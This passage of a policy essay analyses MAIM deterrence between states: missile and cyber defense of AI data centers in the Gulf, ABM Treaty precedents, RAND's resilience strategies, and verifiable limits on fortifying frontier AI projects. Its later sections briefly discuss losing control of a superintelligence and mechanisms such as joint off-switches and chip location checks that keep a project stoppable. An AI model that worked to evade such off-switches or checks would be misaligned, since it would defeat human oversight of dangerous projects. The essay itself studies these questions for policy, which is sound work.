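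Sentinel could be thin because the weaker enemy had few missiles. In the Gulf, the weaker enemy is nearby and has many, while the major power would probably want to keep any missile strike small. Suppose a battery beside the campus has 48 interceptors, the standard load of six THAAD launchers, and fires two at each incoming missile. It can then engage 24 missiles, and we assume it stops nine in ten. Suppose also that three hits disable the campus and that Iran aims 16 missiles at it, about a tenth of the ballistic missiles the Emirates detected in the first two days of the war. The Chinese figures are invented.

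| Attack on the campus | Missiles | Chance of three or more hits |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Chinese strike | 8 | 4% |
| Iranian attack | 16 | 21% |
| Large Chinese strike | 40 | Nearly 100% |

An air defense battery that makes an Iranian attack on a Gulf data center unlikely to succeed will also stop almost any missile strike that China could present as limited. China could overwhelm the battery by firing 40 missiles, but it would then be at war with a country that hosts American troops. How much this matters for MAIM depends on whether China would use missiles at all, rather than hack the data center or bribe an employee.

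### Article IX and the speed of a missile

The United States and the Soviet Union also tried to separate regional from strategic defenses by treaty. Article IX of the ABM Treaty barred both from giving anti-ballistic missile systems or their components to other countries or deploying them outside their own territory. An agreed statement extended the ban to blueprints. Without Article IX, either side could have evaded the limit on the number of sites by building more on allied soil. The ban applied only to defenses against strategic missiles, so the United States could still send its allies Hawk and Patriot batteries.

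By the 1990s the United States was developing defenses against regional missiles that Russia thought could also stop some strategic ones. In September 1997 the two countries, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed agreements distinguishing regional, or theater, defenses from strategic ones. The agreements allowed interceptors with top speeds of up to 3 kilometers a second, provided their owners never tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometers. The same testing limits applied to faster interceptors, but each side was left to judge whether those complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate, and they never took effect.

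Speed was a sensible criterion because a ballistic missile has to go faster to fly farther. On the most efficient path, a missile that travels 1,000 kilometers arrives at about 3 kilometers a second, and one that travels from China to the United States arrives at more than 7. A defense tested only against slow missiles is therefore unlikely to stop a nuclear attack on the American homeland.

The test would not work for a data center in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi is roughly 2,600 kilometers from the western edge of China, within range of China's DF-26 missile. A missile fired from there would arrive at about 4.6 kilometers a second, below the 1997 limit. The agreements would therefore have classed a battery that could stop it as a theater defense, the same as one that could stop only Iranian missiles. The agreements protected each side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM depends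 on a rival being able to hit one particular building.

Article IX lapsed with the treaty in 2002. The United States later put interceptors in Romania and Poland and said they were there to stop missiles from Iran. Russia never accepted this explanation, even though the sites had far too few interceptors to stop its nuclear forces. The United States had also presented Sentinel as a defense against a weaker enemy, with little success in convincing the Soviet Union.

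### THAAD in South Korea

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would place a THAAD battery in South Korea to defend against North Korean missiles. The 1997 agreements would have treated THAAD as a theater defense, and the battery's interceptors could not reach a missile on its way from China to the United States. China objected mainly to the radar. The radar tracks missiles a few hundred kilometers away when it guides interceptors, but the same type of radar can detect them much farther away in a different mode. China feared that the radar would track Chinese missiles soon after launch and help American interceptors elsewhere tell warheads from decoys. Washington and Seoul said they would use only the shorter-range mode, but China had no way to check.

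China put most of the pressure on South Korea, the host. Lotte, the South Korean company that had given up a golf course for the battery, had to close most of its Chinese supermarkets, and the number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell by almost half in 2017. South Korea kept the battery, but that October its foreign minister told parliament that the government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defense network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance.

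The Emirates also bought THAAD, in 2011, and used it in January 2022 to shoot down a missile the Houthis fired from Yemen. China did not mount a similar campaign against the Emirates, although their batteries use the same type of radar. Abu Dhabi is much farther from the Chinese coast and from most of China's missile sites. This suggests that China cares more about what a defense can do to its own nuclear forces than about who owns it.

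### A new battery in Abu Dhabi

In this partly hypothetical case, an American developer trains frontier models at the Abu Dhabi campus, and the host and the patron then add a missile battery, a bunker and a shared cyber defense team. Two people familiar with the real project told Reuters that its site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

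Because the two sites are so close, a battery that protects the campus would probably protect the air base too, and Iran would have reason to see it as cover for aircraft that might bomb Iran. The battery could also weaken Iran's new means of deterrence. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," Rezaei told CNN, and his threat works only if Iran can hit the data centers. If they were well protected, Washington would have less to lose by resuming the war. This is a smaller-scale version of McNamara's argument about defending cities, with the data centers as the hostage, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

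Iran might therefore want to attack before the battery was ready. But its public reaction to the Emirati plans has been more triumphant than alarmed. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents the redesign as proof that Iranian attacks worked, and claims that no Western air defense can protect sites close to American bases. A government newspaper is unlikely to admit that Iran is worried, so this is weak evidence of what Iranian planners think. Even without a new battery, though, the periodic American strikes that continued into the autumn gave Iran a reason to attack.

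China would probably care little about a few more launchers in a country that already has THAAD. It would object more strongly, as it did in South Korea, if the battery came with a radar linked to American homeland defense. The battery would also make a limited Chinese missile strike on the campus very unlikely to succeed, but a government that wanted to avoid war with the United States would be unlikely to order one anyway.

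The Emirates would see the battery as overdue. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary" and that Gulf countries had to reassure their partners and investors. Martin notes that the cost of insuring data centers there is also rising. The host has to decide what else to protect, because interceptors stationed at the campus are not available to defend a desalination plant or a city. Debris from successful interceptions can also cause damage on the ground. In April, it started fires at an Abu Dhabi petrochemical plant, according to NewsX's *Abu Dhabi On Target Again?*.

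The battery would protect American chips and make Washington's promise to the host more believable. It would also use scarce interceptors, and an American crew would commit the United States more firmly to a war it might want to stay out of. Pottinger's proposal would pay for the interceptors but would not reduce that commitment.

### A bunker in the mountains

The Emirates are considering mountain sites for their most sensitive data, including military data. Iran could still attack the equipment outside or less protected targets elsewhere in the country. Iran would lose some of its leverage over the United States, but much less than if the whole campus were underground.

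China would find the bunker harder to interpret, because satellite images would not show whether the computers inside stored Emirati military records or trained an American frontier model. Like the mixed site described earlier, a bunker with a plausible local purpose would be weak evidence of whether Washington was trying to race. The Emirates also agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American chips, so China would have fewer partners inside the country who could tell it what the bunker was for.

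The host would value a bunker partly because it would still be there if American troops left, which could worry Washington. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States keep helping to build secure data centers in the Gulf, with safeguards so that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake it in AI computing. If the alliance broke down, the United States might want to disable chips it had helped to protect, and the bunker would make that harder. It could still cut off new chips, software and maintenance, which would probably be enough. But a country that defends a data center on foreign soil has some reason to keep the ability to disable it.

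### A shared cyber defense team

A shared cyber defense team would do the most to weaken Chinese sabotage. China's realistic ways of disabling a Gulf data center campus are hacking, tampering with equipment and recruiting insiders. Recruiting insiders should be easier in the Emirates than in Texas, because foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the country's population and many of them work for contractors. A team of American and Emirati specialists who searched the networks for intruders and vetted staff and suppliers would block these methods, which missile interceptors and concrete fortifications would not affect.

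So an air defense built against Iran can leave most of MAIM intact, even if it stops small missile strikes by anyone. The cyber team can't single out Iran in the same way, because Iranian and Chinese hackers exploit many of the same flaws, and neither can use a flaw once the team has fixed it. The compromise described earlier, guarding models closely but power and cooling less so, would also be hard to apply here. Iran's drones have already disrupted the power supply of data centers in the region, and the host is unlikely to agree to leave power and cooling open to Iran's hackers.

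Even without a threat of sabotage, Washington would want the resident team to check who enters the building and who uses the chips. Lawfare points out that American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centers abroad, so the United States has few other ways to do this. The team could also confirm that the Emirates were keeping their promise about China. The Emirates might welcome the expertise and still resent foreign officials who could see into their government's computers.

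China could use that resentment. As one of the Emirates' largest trading partners, it could offer investment or threaten to restrict trade to persuade them to limit the team's access. In 2017 it got assurances from South Korea that the United States had not been willing to give. A developer in Texas faces no such pressure, because the government that controls the site is the one China is trying to restrain.

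## The argument that protected data centers make rivalry safer

Several RAND researchers want the United States to make its AI infrastructure harder to disable, which they think would make war less likely. Their position developed from a critique of MAIM.

### RAND's critique of MAIM

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) answered the MAIM paper in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month. Mazarr has since restated their main objections. They doubted that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, or that a government could know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. AI development has no obvious point at which to attack. They also thought the threat might encourage states to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the strike.

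They worried most about how the two governments would behave in the meantime. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each government would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, knowing that the other might attack on ambiguous evidence.

These objections are in some tension. A sensible government won't be quick to launch an attack that is unlikely to work. The objections are easier to reconcile if leaders overrate their chances of success, or if they mostly consider hacking and sabotage, which they can try with little to lose.

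Rehman and colleagues also called the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the attempt to dominate everyone else through superintelligence, and that sabotage in response is self-defense.

### How the Rideout strategy would work

Frelinger and Mueller published their AGI Rideout strategy in April 2026. They consider an all-out race to AGI dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first state to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to leave its leaders as many options as possible. They don't offer a way to win the race or slow it.

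*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, lists five assumptions that it challenges. They are that the United States will reach AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that they will last, that rivals won't attack in the meantime, and that society will cope with the disruption. Each may be plausible. But if each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time:

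0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A nuclear force that can survive an attack can still respond to it. A RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter warned in the 1950s that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases. Submarines and protected silos later made such an attack much less promising. Leaders also gained time to find out whether a warning was real, because they no longer had to launch their weapons immediately or lose them.

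For AI, the first step is to decide what has to survive. Individual buildings can be lost as long as the work continues. In his chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection, Mueller counts laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and even researchers and investors among the possible targets. He lists interception, concealment, hardening, spare capacity (including in allied countries) and the ability to rebuild as ways to protect them.

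Second, some attacks become pointless. In the earlier example of a project spread over five sites, disabling one site for six months delayed a year's work by about five weeks. Few governments would risk a war to cause such a short delay. Cheap covert sabotage would probably continue, but an owner who can absorb it has less need to retaliate.

The third step concerns a state that expects its rival to get ahead. Mueller points out that governments choose between attacking and living with the status quo, and he cites Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. A state that expects to survive its rival's lead is less desperate, so Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. According to the anonymous review,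 they propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI to do this quickly.

Mueller acknowledges that the owner must pay for most protection in advance, and that partial protection may achieve little because the attacker can attack whatever remains exposed. He also admits that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he thinks most protective measures would alarm a rival less than conventional weapons do, because they add little offensive power.

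That comparison doesn't address the worry behind MAIM, which is what a protected project might produce. Mueller's point is much stronger for protection that doesn't shield a bid for superintelligence, such as backup power for hospitals.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his own alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

- **Restraint.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States also avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
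- **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programs, and improves its ability to detect misuse and identify attackers.
- **Keeping pace.** It invests enough in developing and applying AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It protects its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society to keep working through AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

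Mazarr considers resilience the most important. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Testing discoveries and building factories takes time, so even a large advance may take years to produce an advantage. On this view, the more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Bombing Chinese data centers would do little to prevent these.

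The promise of restraint would be hard to rely on. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A state that later gained a large lead could also break its promise, which is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described.

The second and fourth parts of Mazarr's strategy also conflict if both countries adopt them. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese projects while hiding and dispersing some of its own. If China did the same, each country would be hiding projects that the other wanted to monitor. His strategy therefore works best if the protection relies on spare equipment and sites that the other side can see.

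According to the anonymous review, Rideout has a similar problem because it criticizes MAIM for assuming that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet relies on a new intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. A possible answer is that a military idea still has to go through engineering, production and exercises before anyone can use it, as Fearon notes in the Kreps and colleagues collection. Those steps are easier to see than progress in a training run, at least for weapons that need factories, but cyberweapons would give much less warning.

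### Protecting a project or surviving a rival's

"Resilience" covers two aims, which affect a rival differently. A country can protect its own frontier AI project from attack, for example by storing spare transformers. It can also protect its society and armed forces from another country's AI, for example by keeping missile submarines hidden. Frelinger and Mueller and Mazarr recommend both.

In the earlier model, a rival strikes if sB > K, where s is the attack's chance of success, B is what stopping the project is worth to the rival, and K is what the rival would lose by attacking. Protecting the project lowers s, which makes the rival less able to sabotage it. If the rival can tolerate the other side's superintelligence, B falls while s stays the same, so the rival has less reason to attack but is just as able to.

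The table keeps K at 4 and the owner's gains and losses unchanged. The owner still races under attack only if s is below 0.6.

| Change | s | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 10 | No race |
| Owner's defenses halve s | 0.45 | 10 | Race and attack |
| Rival's resilience halves B | 0.90 | 5 | No race |
| Rival's resilience cuts B to 4 | 0.90 | 4 | Unopposed race |
| Both halved | 0.45 | 5 | Unopposed race |

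The rival has the same reason to attack in the second and third rows, since sB is 4.5 in both. The outcomes differ because an owner with halfway defenses takes the risk of racing, while an exposed owner stays out. If s stays at 0.9 and B falls from 10, the outcome changes from no race to an unopposed race once B drops below about 4.4, without a war in between.

The same change also makes an early strike less attractive. When the rival was 50 percent sure that the project was dangerous, striking immediately was worth 0.5 to it. If B is 5, the value is

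0.5 × 0.9 × 5 − 4 = −1.75,

and the rival holds back even if new defenses are about to close its chance to attack. A government that wants to fortify its data centers would therefore do better to wait until its rival feels able to survive the result.

This advice is difficult for the United States to follow because China's resilience matters most here. Stronger American hospitals and power grids reduce America's reasons to attack a Chinese project, but China's reasons to attack an American one depend on what China thinks it could survive. Washington can affect this only indirectly, for example by not trying to track every Chinese submarine, or by sharing vaccines and software patches.

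Some of the necessary measures exist already. Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts think AGI could give a state: weapons that nobody can resist, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's politics. Fearon argues that states can counter the first two. They can hide nuclear forces on submarines and mobile launchers and move them unpredictably, program missiles on computers that have no outside connection, and defeat a shield with decoys or unusual flight paths. On the fourth, he writes that nobody could do much if AGI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, though he considers this fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead.

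Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason not to panic about coming second. He expects accidents as AI spreads, so a country's success will depend on AI's benefits minus the damage. Suppose the leader gains 10 a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to accidents and misuse. A more careful follower starts two years later, gains 10 a year and loses only 1. Six years after the leader starts, each has accumulated 36, and from then on the follower is ahead. But the follower can benefit from its lower losses only if the leader doesn't use its first years to disarm or coerce it.

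Protecting society doesn't always reassure a rival, either. A missile shield over American cities would bring back the 1960s problem of city defenses. Survivable missiles, backup communications and disaster planning don't have this drawback.

### Hardening a project in order to win

Wildeford and Delaney describe another alternative to MAIM, this one intended to keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. The United States would harden its AI projects, make their progress hard for China to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. They call this "a risky strategy", but say it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders. They point out that accepting MAIM could mean locking in the current balance of power and giving up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic.

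A well-coordinated version of MAIM, with inspections and regular talks, might be safer than protecting data centers. But the two governments could easily end up with vague threats and poor intelligence instead, so the comparison is fairer than it may look.

Their plan needs the threat of massive retaliation because a milder threat might not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player who is behind may trade a rook for a queen. If China expected to lose, it might accept the destruction of its own data centers in return for destroying America's. But a threat of massive retaliation is harder to believe, because carrying it out could lead to nuclear war. It also works badly against covert sabotage, because the victim may never find out who was responsible.

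Secrecy is most likely to cause a mistaken attack when the rival is already frightened, and announcing a hope of decisive victory would frighten it. In the model's terms, this strategy lowers s and raises K, but it also raises B.

Some of the construction under Rideout would look the same from the outside. Hendrycks and colleagues aim MAIM at an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which Frelinger and Mueller don't propose. Yet spare chips and reinforced buildings could help a government win as well as avoid disaster. The anonymous review warns that China might interpret American hardening as preparation for a breakout, even if the intention is defensive. It offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, but the earlier examples of Sentinel and THAAD suggest that explanations alone would not reassure them.

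### What MAIM's supporters reply

Hendrycks and Khoja think many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence. A government can misread its rival's progress and attack too early whether or not anyone has adopted MAIM. They expect an "opaque, heavily hardened race" to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. They think talks, inspections and a known series of milder steps would make a mistaken attack less likely.

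They also warn that a state too far behind to compete, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Strong protection would remove both hopes. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack too, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

This reply works best against the objection about secrecy, since interceptors and spare transformers don't conceal anything. The objection does apply to RAND's proposals insofar as they include concealment. But Rehman and colleagues also have a point that the reply doesn't fully answer. Misjudgments may happen in any race, but a government that has publicly promised to attack is under more pressure to act on them.

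Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that hardening takes resources away from research. The earlier estimate that burial would add about an eighth to the cost of a $30 billion cluster gives a rough idea of how much. A developer on a fixed budget could afford only about 89 percent as many chips. If its pace depended only on chips, 24 months of work would take 27, and a six-month lead over an unprotected rival would shrink to three months. If the rival buried its own data centers at the same relative cost, its 30 months of work would take almost 34, and the lead would grow slightly.

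The slowdown is largest for a state that hardens its data centers alone, and it may be too small to stop a determined one. According to the anonymous review, Frelinger and Mueller describe Rideout as relatively cheap. The reviewer doubts this, because dispersal, redundancy and new agencies would also take engineers and computing power away from research.

### What the two sides disagree about

**How decisive a lead would be.** Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year". At that pace, a state six months ahead would have five years' worth of extra research. Mazarr doubts such a leap will occur, and Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through an economy and its armed forces.

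Mueller also didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, but that timeline looks less certain after Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that automated research had grown. His point about slow adoption could still hold if AGI came sooner. But if a lead were decisive, no amount of preparation would lower B much. In the words of the anonymous review, riding out the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance". If leads are modest, however, MAIM's threat is less believable, because few governments would risk a war over a temporary disadvantage.

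Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese officials see AI competition as gradual and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If they continue to think so, China has less motive for sabotage than MAIM assumes. An American announcement that victory was near could quickly change their view.

Suppose each of two governments has a 2 percent chance per year of attacking a harmless project by mistake. The chance of at least one such attack is 11 percent over three years and 33 percent over ten. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as temporary, so they can accept a higher annual risk than someone who expects it to become permanent.

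The harm from a mistake also depends on the kind of attack. Rehman and colleagues doubt that intelligence could ever be good enough to justify a war, and they seem right about missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder starts with milder sabotage, where a mistake may set a harmless company back a few weeks. But even a small attack can escalate if the victim discovers it during a crisis and thinks it is the start of a larger one. Mueller therefore recommends better methods of identifying attackers, whichever strategy a government prefers.

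**People disagree about whether slowing the race is itself a goal.** Some would welcome vulnerable data centers even if rivalry between states posed no danger. MIRI recalls a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wanted the moratorium's members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Putting data centers in bunkers would make such strikes harder. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress, so they consider the slowdown from hardening a drawback.

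This difference rests on another factual disagreement, about how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence and how bad that would be. Jackson considers futures between great abundance and human extinction, in which AI does serious but survivable damage. Preparing hospitals, power grids and governments would help a great deal in those futures, but it would do little against an AI that nobody could stop. If such an AI were the main danger, a rival's ability to shut down the project early might be worth preserving, even at some risk of war.

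## Agreements to limit defenses of data centers

If rivals should remain able to stop a dangerous project, governments could agree to limit how well they defend such projects. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "formal understandings" against fortification and cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent, but they don't propose any terms. An agreement would have to specify which data centers it covers, which defenses it limits, what it exempts and how it counts sites in allied countries.

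### What the clauses might say

The rules in this table are only examples.

| Clause | Possible rule | Satellites could check | Inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Any data center drawing over 100 megawatts | Substations, cooling equipment, heat | Number and type of chips |
| Burial | No computer halls below ground | Digging, visible roofs | Rooms under a building, thickness of concrete |
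| Interceptors | One battery within 50 kilometers | Launchers and radars in the open | Whether launchers are loaded, hidden reloads |
| Dispersal | No training run across more than two sites | New buildings | Which sites work together |
| Exemptions | Fire protection, short-range drone defense, ordinary cybersecurity | Guns and nets outdoors | Nearly everything about cybersecurity |
| Allied sites | Count toward the country whose companies control the chips | Location and size | Who uses the chips |

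Power draw is the easiest way to define a large site. With cooling included, an AI chip of the mid-2020s needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts can run about 50,000 to 67,000 of them. But a fixed power limit soon goes out of date. If chips do 40 percent more work per watt each year, a 100-megawatt site can do more than five times as much computing after five years. A limit on computing power would avoid this, but satellites can't see which chips are inside a building.

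Either limit gives developers a reason to split up their projects. A one-gigawatt project spread over twenty sites of 50 megawatts would escape the agreement altogether. The agreement could treat sites that train the same model as a single site, but only someone with access to their networks could tell which sites those are.

A ban on underground computer halls would be easier to check than a maximum depth, because satellites can detect digging but can't measure the concrete once builders have covered it with soil. Even temporary covers can cause disputes. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States had put over Minuteman silos while strengthening them, because the shelters blocked the view from space. The United States said the shelters protected the concrete from the weather.

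Interceptors are harder to limit because batteries such as the Patriot travel on trucks and could reach a data center soon after a crisis began. A battery may also protect other sites. The one in the Abu Dhabi example would protect an air base as well as the campus, so keeping it outside an agreed radius could leave the base exposed.

The exemptions could defeat the purpose of the agreement. No government would forbid fire protection, or nets and jammers against a terrorist's drone. Governments would also be unlikely to forbid spare transformers, since operators need them after storms and breakdowns too. But in the earlier comparison, spare equipment cut the delay from an attack on power and cooling from six months to one. An agreement that banned bunkers and interceptors but allowed spares would leave a rival with only one very effective physical attack, a missile strike on the computer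 halls, which is the attack most likely to start a war. To preserve milder options, the agreement would also have to limit spares and cybersecurity, which would require governments to order companies to leave their systems vulnerable to hacking.

The ABM Treaty banned missile defenses on allied territory. A similar ban on data centers would cost the host countries enormous investments, so an agreement would probably have to count data centers in allied countries toward its limits instead. Otherwise, developers could move their best-protected projects to the Gulf. The host would also have to consent to any limits and inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, offers a precedent, because five European countries that hosted the American missiles agreed to admit Soviet inspectors. But those countries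 were losing foreign missiles, whereas the Emirates would be giving up protection against a neighbor that had already attacked them.

### Why radars were easier to verify

The ABM Treaty relied on satellites and other national means of surveillance to verify compliance. Article XII (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) barred each side from interfering with the other's surveillance or deliberately hiding things from it. A joint commission dealt with ambiguous cases, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

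This was usually enough, because a national missile defense needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 the United States discovered one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* says a satellite spotted it on a routine sweep. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's archive, describes a complex 479 feet long with antennas 22 stories tall, and says it would probably begin operating in 1988.

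The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one met neither condition. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note from December 1986, since published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty. The government admitted this publicly in 1989.

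So the United States found the violation about five years before the radar could have operated, though the dispute about its purpose lasted longer. A 1985 Los Angeles Times article, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, quoted an American general who wanted future treaties to state their objectives more clearly. But the rule on radars worked fairly well because it concerned location and direction, which a photograph could show. A ban on defending superintelligence projects would depend on what a building was for, so stating the ban's objectives clearly wouldn't make it much easier to verify.

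### Inspections that would help an attacker

Inspectors could check much of what satellites can't, but a government may not want them to. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that an agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible.

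They also work out when a deal can do without inspectors. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

For data centers, λ is the chance that a month of cheating produces a finished defense, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an unfinished one. G is the value of the finished defense to the cheater, k is the monthly cost of building it, and S is the two sides' combined gain from a deal. Suppose G is 10, S is 2 and k is 0.2. If λ is 5 percent, the rival has to detect cheating only 11 percent of the time. That rises to 33 percent if λ is 10 percent, and to 88 percent if λ is 20 percent. If λ is above 22 percent, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater too often finishes first.

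A bunker that takes years to dig has a low λ, while a missile battery on trucks has a high one. Arms agreements between the world wars followed the same pattern. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, since everyone could see a battleship during the years it took to build. They failed to limit military aircraft because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

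Britain opposed inspections in that period partly because they would have shown how little war material it had. Coe and Vaynman quote an Admiralty warning that some stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The United States might likewise not want Chinese inspectors to count its Patriot interceptors, after using so many of them against Iran.

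Their account of Iraq shows the danger of treating a refusal of inspections as proof of bad intentions, as Hendrycks and Khoja come close to doing. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office responsible for his personal security to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and what inspectors learned there could have helped that effort. When Iraq obstructed the inspections, senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

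Most states refuse inspections that would expose them to attack. MAIM's supporters could reply that this objection doesn't apply to their proposal, because MAIM is meant to leave states exposed in this way. That reply holds only if inspections expose only dangerous projects. If an inspector learned which transformers had no spares, the site would be easier to disable whatever it was being used for, including hospital or military work. The information could also reach a country outside the agreement, such as Iran.

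*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of 24 military technologies, suggests which defenses might be easiest to limit. It found that agreements fail most often when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike and both are widely used, as with cyber weapons and drones. In those cases, only intrusive inspections can catch cheating, and they reveal too much other information. By these criteria, cybersecurity is about the hardest defense to limit. Interceptors are easy to recognize, but they are part of a country's wider air defense, so inspecting them would reveal a lot. Underground halls for AI computers are rare and fairly easy to recognize during construction, so a ban on them would be the most practical limit.

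A ban on burying data centers would achieve less than it appears to, since burial leaves the power and cooling equipment exposed. Its main benefit would be preventing the alarm that digging causes.

Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with a common explanation, given by Coe and Vaynman, that better satellites allowed the superpowers to limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to do so in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles had also moved into silos, so they no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft. If they are right, better surveillance of data centers may not be enough to make an agreement possible. Developers might also have to build training campuses that look different from ordinary cloud sites, as they would if they followed Delaney's advice to keep the two separate.

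### Owners and hosts who want protection

Private companies own most AI data centers. The American government would need a law to stop them from protecting their property, and might have to compensate them. Commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners either bear the risk themselves or buy separate cover. An insurer that sells this cover has reason to prefer a protected site.

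Countries outside the agreement are a larger obstacle. A bilateral agreement would limit what China and the United States could do to protect data centers, but wouldn't stop Iran from attacking them. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty over a similar problem. Announcing the withdrawal in December 2001, President Bush argued that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states.

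The attacks of 2026 make that argument much easier to repeat. A president who signed a limit would have to explain to workers at a data center, and to customers who had lost their data, why the government had agreed to leave the site exposed. A host such as the Emirates would find this even harder because it would be giving up protection for a bargain between two distant powers. Exempting defenses against regional threats would help politically, but it would also allow air-defense batteries that can stop a small Chinese strike.

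### Keeping a protected project stoppable

The alternative is to let owners protect their buildings and give rivals some other way to check or stop the work inside.

Inspectors could check what a data center is running rather than how strong its walls are. International inspectors have decades of experience with nuclear plants, but no comparable regime exists for AI training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on-site and report only whether the site was complying, so that no foreign official would see the developer's secrets. They called this "speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025. The INF Treaty used a simpler version of the idea, a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. But software can change within minutes, unlike a missile's size and shape, and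 each country might suspect the other of tampering with the AI inspector.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to know that its rival has crossed a line before it can credibly threaten to respond, and without inspections it often won't know. The state would have to threaten something else, such as its rival's assets unrelated to AI.

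**Chip location checks** are the closest to ordinary use. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within a millisecond shows that the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away by fiber. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it had developed optional software that would let customers check where their chips were. An arms agreement would need checks that owners couldn't switch off and that covered both chips already sold and those made in China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, because the country is trying to develop its own.

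Even universal checks would show only where the chips were, but that would still help against secret sites. Barnett and Scher think a hidden data center would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking all AI chips early.

Hendrycks and colleagues name joint off-switches as a way to stabilize MAIM but don't describe one. A chip might, for example, stop working unless it received a new digital permit from both governments every week. A rival could then stop the project by withholding a permit, even if the data center were buried. Barnett and Scher ask for a "palatable and viable version" of rivals placing bombs under each other's data centers, and a switch like this might qualify.

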